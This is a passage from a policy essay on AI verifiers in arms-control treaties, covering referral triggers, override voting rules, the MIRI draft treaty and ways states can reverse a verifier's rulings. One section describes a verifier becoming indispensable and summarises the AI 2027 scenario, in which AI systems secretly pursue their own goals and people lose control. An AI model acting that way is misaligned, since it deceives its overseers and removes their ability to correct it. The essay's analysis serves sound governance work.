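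One way to trigger referrals without relying on the verifier's self-assessment is to let any party demand one. This would catch cases that matter to at least one party, but an accused state would demand a referral every time if its conduct counted as lawful in the meantime. A quota would limit this, but it would have to be small, since 100 parties making ten demands each a year would generate 1,000 questions. Parties not involved in a case would also need to see the verifier's findings, because they could not object to a reading they didn't know about.

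Another trigger is disagreement between models. Engineers would give each case to several models from different developers and refer it to the states if the models' readings differed. This resembles the compulsory French system, in which conflict between courts proved that the law was in doubt, so no judge had to admit to being unsure.

If a verifier refers a term to the states only when models disagree, it may miss ambiguous terms because models can agree for bad reasons. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "monoculture" when different models resolve ambiguous terms the same way. They cite research in which models asked for prominent figures in various fields kept naming the same few people, even in different languages. Models do sometimes disagree, and the paper also cites work in which they applied incompatible definitions of "hate speech". But even independent models would miss many open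 questions. If three independent models each have an 80 per cent chance of choosing the more popular of two readings, all three will agree 52 per cent of the time, and the question will not be referred. With ten independent models, this would happen about 11 per cent of the time. Ten models trained on much of the same text would miss more, and nobody has measured how many more for treaty language.

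Models can also disagree because one of them has misread a clear clause. A lawyer would therefore need to check each disagreement quickly before it went to the states, and that lawyer would have some of the power that the procedure was meant to take from the verifier.

Random audits would show how well any of these triggers worked. A panel of lawyers from several countries would examine findings that the verifier had not referred and count how many involved an open question. Suppose they examined 300 of the 199,000 and found none. They could then be 95 per cent confident that the true share was below about 1 per cent, but that could still mean almost 2,000 missed questions, twice as many as the verifier referred. To lower that upper limit to about 200, they would have to examine 3,000 findings. At half an hour each, this would take 1,500 hours, or most of a working year for one lawyer, which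 is a small amount of work for a treaty that matters to its parties. But by the time the panel finds an open question, the verifier will already have ruled on it, so the states will need some way to replace the ruling.

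## When does filling gaps become governing, and can states reverse it?

Even with the best referral procedure, a verifier will sometimes settle an open question without asking anyone. Its interpretation is only a suggestion if the states can replace it at their next meeting, but it becomes a rule if they cannot.

This suggests that a verifier governs to the extent that its readings bind states that did not agree to them and cannot reverse them without intolerable consequences. A reading binds a state in this sense if the state suffers for ignoring it, even if the verifier officially only gives advice.

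Simpler tests pick out the wrong cases. A test that treated all gap-filling as governing would count the American seismologists who chose an equation for Soviet nuclear tests as governing the Soviet Union. Their choice did harm, but the two governments could later replace it with on-site measurements. A test for departures from the text would be useless where the text is silent. A test of formal powers would miss an advisory verifier whose findings every government followed.

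People will disagree about what is "tolerable", and a consequence that a large country hardly notices might ruin a small one. The same verifier could merely advise the United States while governing Uruguay, so the test has to be applied to each state separately.

### How the voting rule sets the verifier's freedom

States can reverse a ruling most directly by an override, which replaces the verifier's reading with their own. The number of votes an override needs determines how much freedom the verifier has. Suppose five states have a treaty that limits how much anthrax culture a vaccine plant may keep, but gives no figure. The states prefer limits of 10, 12, 14, 19 and 20 litres, and each dislikes a limit more the further that limit is from the one it prefers. The verifier rules that the limit is 17 litres.

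| Votes needed to override | Rulings that stand | What happens to the 17-litre ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | Anything from 10 to 20 | It stands |
| Four of five | Anything from 12 to 19 | It stands |
| Three of five | Only 14 | The states can replace it with 14 |

If changing a ruling requires unanimity, the state that wants 20 blocks any reduction and the state that wants 10 blocks any increase. The ruling of 17 therefore stands, even though three of the five states want a lower limit. The states could overturn only a ruling outside the range of limits they want. If the verifier chose 23, for example, all five would prefer 20.

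Under a four-fifths rule, four of the five states must want to move the limit in the same direction. They would raise a limit of 11, because every state except the one that wants 10 prefers a higher limit. They would not raise a limit of 12, because it satisfies the second state and only three still want an increase. By the same reasoning, they would lower a limit only if it were above 19, so any limit from 12 to 19 would stay in place.

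A simple majority needs only three votes, so the states that want 10, 12 and 14 can bring 17 down to 14. The process stops there because two states want less, two want more, and neither pair can win without the state that wants 14.

Voting also takes effort. Suppose that arranging a vote is as bad for each government as living with a limit two litres further from the one it prefers. Then even if a simple majority could overturn a ruling, any ruling from 12 to 16 litres would stand, because a vote could bring the limit at most two litres closer to the one preferred by the middle state, whose vote both sides need.

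Ginsburg, in *Bounded Discretion in International Judicial Lawmaking*, argues that a tribunal's power to make law grows with the number of parties, the difficulty of overruling it and how much a state would lose by leaving. The five states illustrate the first two factors. A sixth member that wanted 30 litres would widen the range under unanimity to between 10 and 30. Ginsburg rated the power of the EU's Court of Justice as "unlimited" where governments had to be unanimous to correct it. He rated the WTO's tribunals very high, NAFTA's, with three parties, medium, and arbitrators whom two states appoint for a single dispute low.

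In 2005, Ginsburg thought American fears of runaway tribunals were overblown because powerful states have many ways to restrain them. He was right that the United States had the means, but it could use them against the WTO's Appellate Body only by ending appeals for every member.

States can override a court's rulings, but doing so is slow. *Political and constitutional overrides* (Larsson 2020) examined 27 rulings between 1997 and 2008 in which the EU court favoured deeper integration against the wishes of governments with at least 30 per cent of the votes. Later legislation changed the effect of seven of them and nullified three. In 2006, for example, the court decided that a national health service could have to repay the full cost of a patient's hospital treatment abroad, and a 2011 directive capped the repayment at what the treatment would have cost at home. Governments took until 2018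 to respond to the court's 2007 ruling on a Latvian company's workers in Sweden, and they addressed only one of the three disputed points. Governments did not cut the court's powers in any of the 27 cases.

A court may also adjust its rulings to avoid an override. *Judicial Independence and Political Uncertainty* (Larsson and Naurin, 2016) found a strong correlation between the EU court's rulings and the political signals it received, beyond what legal merit explained. The paper called override "a fairly blunt mechanism", since judges can misjudge the risk. An AI verifier would not adjust its rulings like this unless trained to. Engineers could train it on past overrides, but it would then learn which governments can get the votes for an override as well as what the treaty means.

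Making override easy also has a drawback. When three states lower the limit to 14, they impose it on the two that wanted 19 and 20, just as the verifier would have by choosing 14 itself. Russia made much the same complaint when the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted on nerve-acting aerosols. A four-fifths rule is a reasonable compromise, since it protects small minorities and still lets the states correct a ruling that nearly all of them dislike.

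### Who could overrule the technical body in the MIRI draft

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, that sets policy, and a technical body under a Director-General that maintains the definitions and coordinates the checking. Either Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, but the Council needs consensus to take any positive decision itself.

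The veto tightly limits the technical body, because either member can reject a reading without persuading the other. But a veto only removes a reading, and both members must agree on a replacement. Suppose the technical body decides that the post-training cap covers new models, and China vetoes the decision. Article III does not settle whether the cap then excludes new models or the question is open again. If the cap excludes them, China's veto has the same effect as a ruling in its favour. If the question is open, the next laboratory faces the same uncertainty, and either American or Chinese inspectors can stop a large training run, since both must approve it.

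A Council member could probably also veto a finding against itself, unless the negotiators excluded compliance findings from the veto. The other member would still have its own intelligence services and could impose sanctions or, as a last resort, use force.

The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and can recall the person early. Recall is a positive decision, so it presumably needs consensus, and a member that likes the Director-General's interpretations could block it. When the term ends, either member could leave the post empty by rejecting every candidate, much as the United States blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body. The technical body proposes changes to definitions through the Director-General, so an empty post would also stop it from proposing updates.

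The other parties have no vote, although the Council may invite some of them to join its discussions. They would have to follow any interpretation that Washington and Beijing accepted. They would lose a lot by leaving, because the draft denies countries outside the agreement access to AI chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. According to MIRI, a departing state must also give 12 months' notice, during which the others may act to ensure that it does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence. By the test above, the technical body would hardly govern the two Council members, but together with them it would govern the other parties.

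Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI, and they point out that an agreement is easier to adapt when fewer parties have to approve changes. Two governments could indeed correct a bad interpretation much faster than the 35 on the IAEA's Board of Governors, but the correction would serve the interests of those two.

Under Article II, the scope of "dangerous AI activities" may be "elaborated and modified through the operation of the Agreement" and the technical body's activities. If the findings of an AI verifier working for that body count as part of this operation, each one could widen or narrow what the treaty forbids. States that want to avoid this should specify that the scope changes only when the technical body announces a change and gives the parties time to object.

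### Delegation, trusteeship and consent

Ginsburg first defends judge-made law by pointing to the effort of negotiating. Governments leave treaties vague because some events are too unlikely to be worth arguing about, or because the issue will be clearer once a real case arises. They may also not know which side of a future dispute they will be on. Appointing an interpreter lets them sign now and leave the details for later. He adds that states often need an agreed answer more than a particular one, as drivers need to know which side of the road to use.

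This describes much of a verifier's work well. Laboratories could plan around either rule on adding training runs together, as long as they knew which applied. But it fits poorly with a dispute over "peaceful purposes", where the states want different outcomes. States may also take a long time to reject an answer that does not suit them. The 1927 *Lotus* judgment on Turkey's prosecution of a French officer stood until a convention reversed it in 1958.

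The delegation argument also assumes that the interpreter acts as the states' agent and does not pursue its own preferences. Alter (2008) argues in *Agents or Trustees?* that this misdescribes international judges. She calls them trustees because governments choose them for their professional reputation, tell them to use their own judgement and expect them to serve someone else, such as the public. Threats to cut a trustee's budget or rewrite the mandate tend not to work, because judges care more about their standing as judges and governments seldom agree to carry out the threats. Removing the judges altogether also destroys whatever the governments valued in the court. Governments therefore mostly try to persuade judges or discredit their rulings.

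Alter accepts that governments have some influence when they choose judges. *Agents, trustees, and international courts* (Elsig and Pollack, 2012) tests the agent model on appointments at the WTO.

An AI verifier fits neither model well. It has no career, so a threat not to renew its mandate would not influence it, and it has no professional honour to protect. But its operator can rewrite its instructions overnight, which no government can do to a judge. Much therefore depends on who controls the operator. A company that relies on one government's contracts would probably act as that government's agent, even if the AI seemed neutral.

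In *Beyond Dispute*, Armin von Bogdandy and Ingo Venzke focus more on what justifies this power. They argue that international courts exercise public authority when they make law, but that, unlike national courts, they have no legislature that can readily change it. Their example is investment arbitration. When governments could not agree on rules for protecting foreign investors, the World Bank's general counsel, Aron Broches, proposed "procedure before substance", which meant setting up tribunals first and letting the law follow. The tribunals did develop the law, and after its economic crisis Argentina found that their rules left it little room to maintain public order without risking large payments to investors. Governments that adopted a vague AI treaty and a powerful verifier would be repeating Broches's approach.

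*In whose name?* (2012) points out that many national courts give judgment in the name of the people, while international courts do not say in whose name they decide. The article suggests more open procedures and possibly elections, and argues that national constitutional bodies should keep the ability to contest international rulings. A later book with the same title rejects the older answer that the consent of states is enough, because that answer treats courts only as a means of settling disputes and ignores the rules they make for everyone else. Parliaments could not elect a language model, but they could vote on who operates it and on its instructions. National courts could also refuse to enforce findings that exceeded the model's mandate.

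Defenders of sovereignty give the opposite answer. They argue that a state consents only to the text of a treaty. On this view, a state that agreed to limit training runs has not agreed to whatever a verifier later decides a training run is. The United States made a similar argument against the Appellate Body. In a separate article, Alter (2008) distinguishes delegation by which governments bind themselves from delegation that binds others. She accepts that the first inherently compromises sovereignty, but thinks courts seldom exceed their mandate. An AI verifier would bind every party that could not veto its findings. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would mostly be binding other states rather than themselves.

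The sovereignty argument is strong where governments deliberately left a question open or expressly forbade the verifier to settle it. It is weaker elsewhere, because a government that signs a vague text and appoints someone to apply it has agreed to some reading, even if it hoped for a different one. A signature given twenty years ago is a weak reason to accept a reading that nobody foresaw, but it is a better reason if the states could have changed the reading at any time since and chose not to. The test therefore depends on whether states can reverse a reading as well as on whether they consented.

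### From verifier to ruler

People who worry about losing control of AI would point out that every voting rule assumes the verifier will obey the vote. Even an obedient verifier could become indispensable. It might begin by flagging suspicious purchases, and inspectors who found its flags reliable might stop checking them. Governments might then let its findings shut down a state's AI chips automatically, because a committee would take too long, and the inspectorate might stop hiring people who could do the work by hand. The treaty would still contain the override clause, but states would hesitate to suspend the verifier because they would have nothing to replace it with.

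The scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, takes the idea to an extreme. American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a new one to keep the peace between their countries. In the scenario's darker ending, the systems secretly serve their own goals, and people permanently lose control. This is fiction about machines far more capable than any verifier governments have discussed, so it isn't evidence that a system for checking declarations would take power. But it does illustrate that in joint design, two governments can each guard against the other and both miss a fault that their systems share.

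Scher and colleagues are pessimistic about this too. They think nobody can reliably explain an AI's individual decisions or predict its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, and their draft leaves the approval of training runs to people.

The verifier would be less likely to go from filling gaps to governing if the treaty gave it no means of carrying out its own findings and left people to interpret the clauses that limit it. For example, if a state asked whether a vote to override the verifier was valid, people would have to answer.

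States could also keep human inspectors in practice by having them decide some findings from scratch. If they decided 2 per cent of 200,000 findings a year, at three hours each, the work would take about seven full-time staff. Replacing the verifier entirely would take about 360. Seven people could preserve the skill and train others, but states would still face a gap of many months if they switched the system off. That gap might be acceptable for a treaty on biological weapons, but the MIRI drafters, who fear a single secret project, would find it much harder to accept.

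### Tools for reversal

States could provide that a finding binds only the parties to that case, as Article 59 of the International Court of Justice's statute does for its judgments. Such a rule has almost no downside, but it has not stopped the court from relying on its past decisions. Ginsburg found that it cited its own earlier decisions in 26 per cent of its cases between 1948 and 2002. States could go further with an AI verifier and keep its old findings out of everything it reads, though this would make its findings somewhat less consistent. But judges need precedents to pass a reading from one to another, whereas a single model would tend to repeat its reading even without access to its old findings. Removing the precedents would prevent gradual drift but do little about a misreading that the model acquired in training.

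Published reasons let governments see which readings they might want to reverse, but they also make those readings more influential. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which the two countries set up after the hostage crisis of 1979–81, heard several hundred claims individually and published its opinions. Ginsburg credits those two choices with turning a settlement of old claims into a source of law for other countries, on questions such as what counts as expropriation. Private commercial arbitrators rarely publish their opinions, so outsiders cannot tell whether they decide similar cases the same way.

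Publishing the inspectorate's reasons could also reveal laboratories' secrets, but if all the reasons were confidential, a company that wanted to comply could not find out what the rule was. A short public statement of each new interpretation, without the facts of the case, would avoid most of both problems. The published reasons may still not be what produced the model's answer.

Freezing the model would keep its interpretations stable and give states a version to return to if an update went badly. It would also preserve the model's mistakes, so states would have to correct each one with a written instruction.

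A frozen model is also easier to cheat. Each party might demand a copy to check the findings, and its laboratories could then run a hundred versions of a plan through the model and carry out one that passed. States could instead keep the only copy in a secure facility under joint guard and let governments submit a limited number of test questions, but they would then be less sure that the operator was using the version they had approved.

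Regular review is comparatively easy, and the MIRI draft provides for a conference every three years. A verifier that made 10,000 findings a year would make 30,000 between conferences, so the delegates would need a list of the disputed readings in advance, and someone would have to choose what went on it. A greater difficulty is that a review changes nothing unless the delegates agree, as the Biological Weapons Convention's parties have found, so a government that benefits from the verifier's reading can keep it in place by withholding agreement until the conference ends.

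Expiry dates would put the burden on that government instead. If every new reading lapsed after two years unless the states renewed it, those that liked it would have to win the votes to keep it. If the verifier may rule on the question again after a reading lapses, the same model will probably give the same answer, and the expiry date will have achieved nothing. If the conduct the reading prohibited becomes lawful, states may feel forced to renew a reading they dislike.

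Suppose vaccine plants would keep 50 litres if there were no limit. The five states would then renew even a limit of 45 litres, because each prefers 45 to 50. The verifier would have more freedom under this renewal rule than under unanimous override, which kept the limit between 10 and 20 litres. To prevent this, the states must be able to amend a reading when they renew it, instead of only accepting or rejecting it.

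Renewing interpretations also takes time. If the verifier had settled 80 open questions, a two-year limit would bring 40 back each year, using most of the capacity of a commission that could handle 50. Companies would have to plan around rules that might expire. Short limits are therefore best kept for interpretations that at least one party has formally disputed, with longer limits for the rest.

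Under the MIRI draft, the Director-General's emergency changes lapse after thirty days unless the Council approves them. But the draft does not expressly stop the Director-General from issuing a slightly different change on the thirty-first day. A laboratory could also prepare a training run and wait for an emergency limit to lapse.

Withdrawal is the only one of these tools that a state can always use without anyone else's consent. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction after the court agreed to hear Nicaragua's case against it. The United States lost little by doing so, because the arrangement was optional and it remained in the UN. Several Caribbean states set up their own court after judges in London restricted the death penalty. Leaving an arms control treaty would be much riskier, because the other parties might then arm as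 well.

Threats to withdraw work mainly for states whose departure would wreck the agreement. Under the MIRI draft, a threat from the United States would be enough to change an interpretation, but one from Uruguay would not. Making it easier to leave would help Uruguay, but it would also help a government that wanted to build superintelligence. The drafters therefore have good reason to make leaving hard, which makes it more important that parties outside the Council have a vote on what the treaty means.
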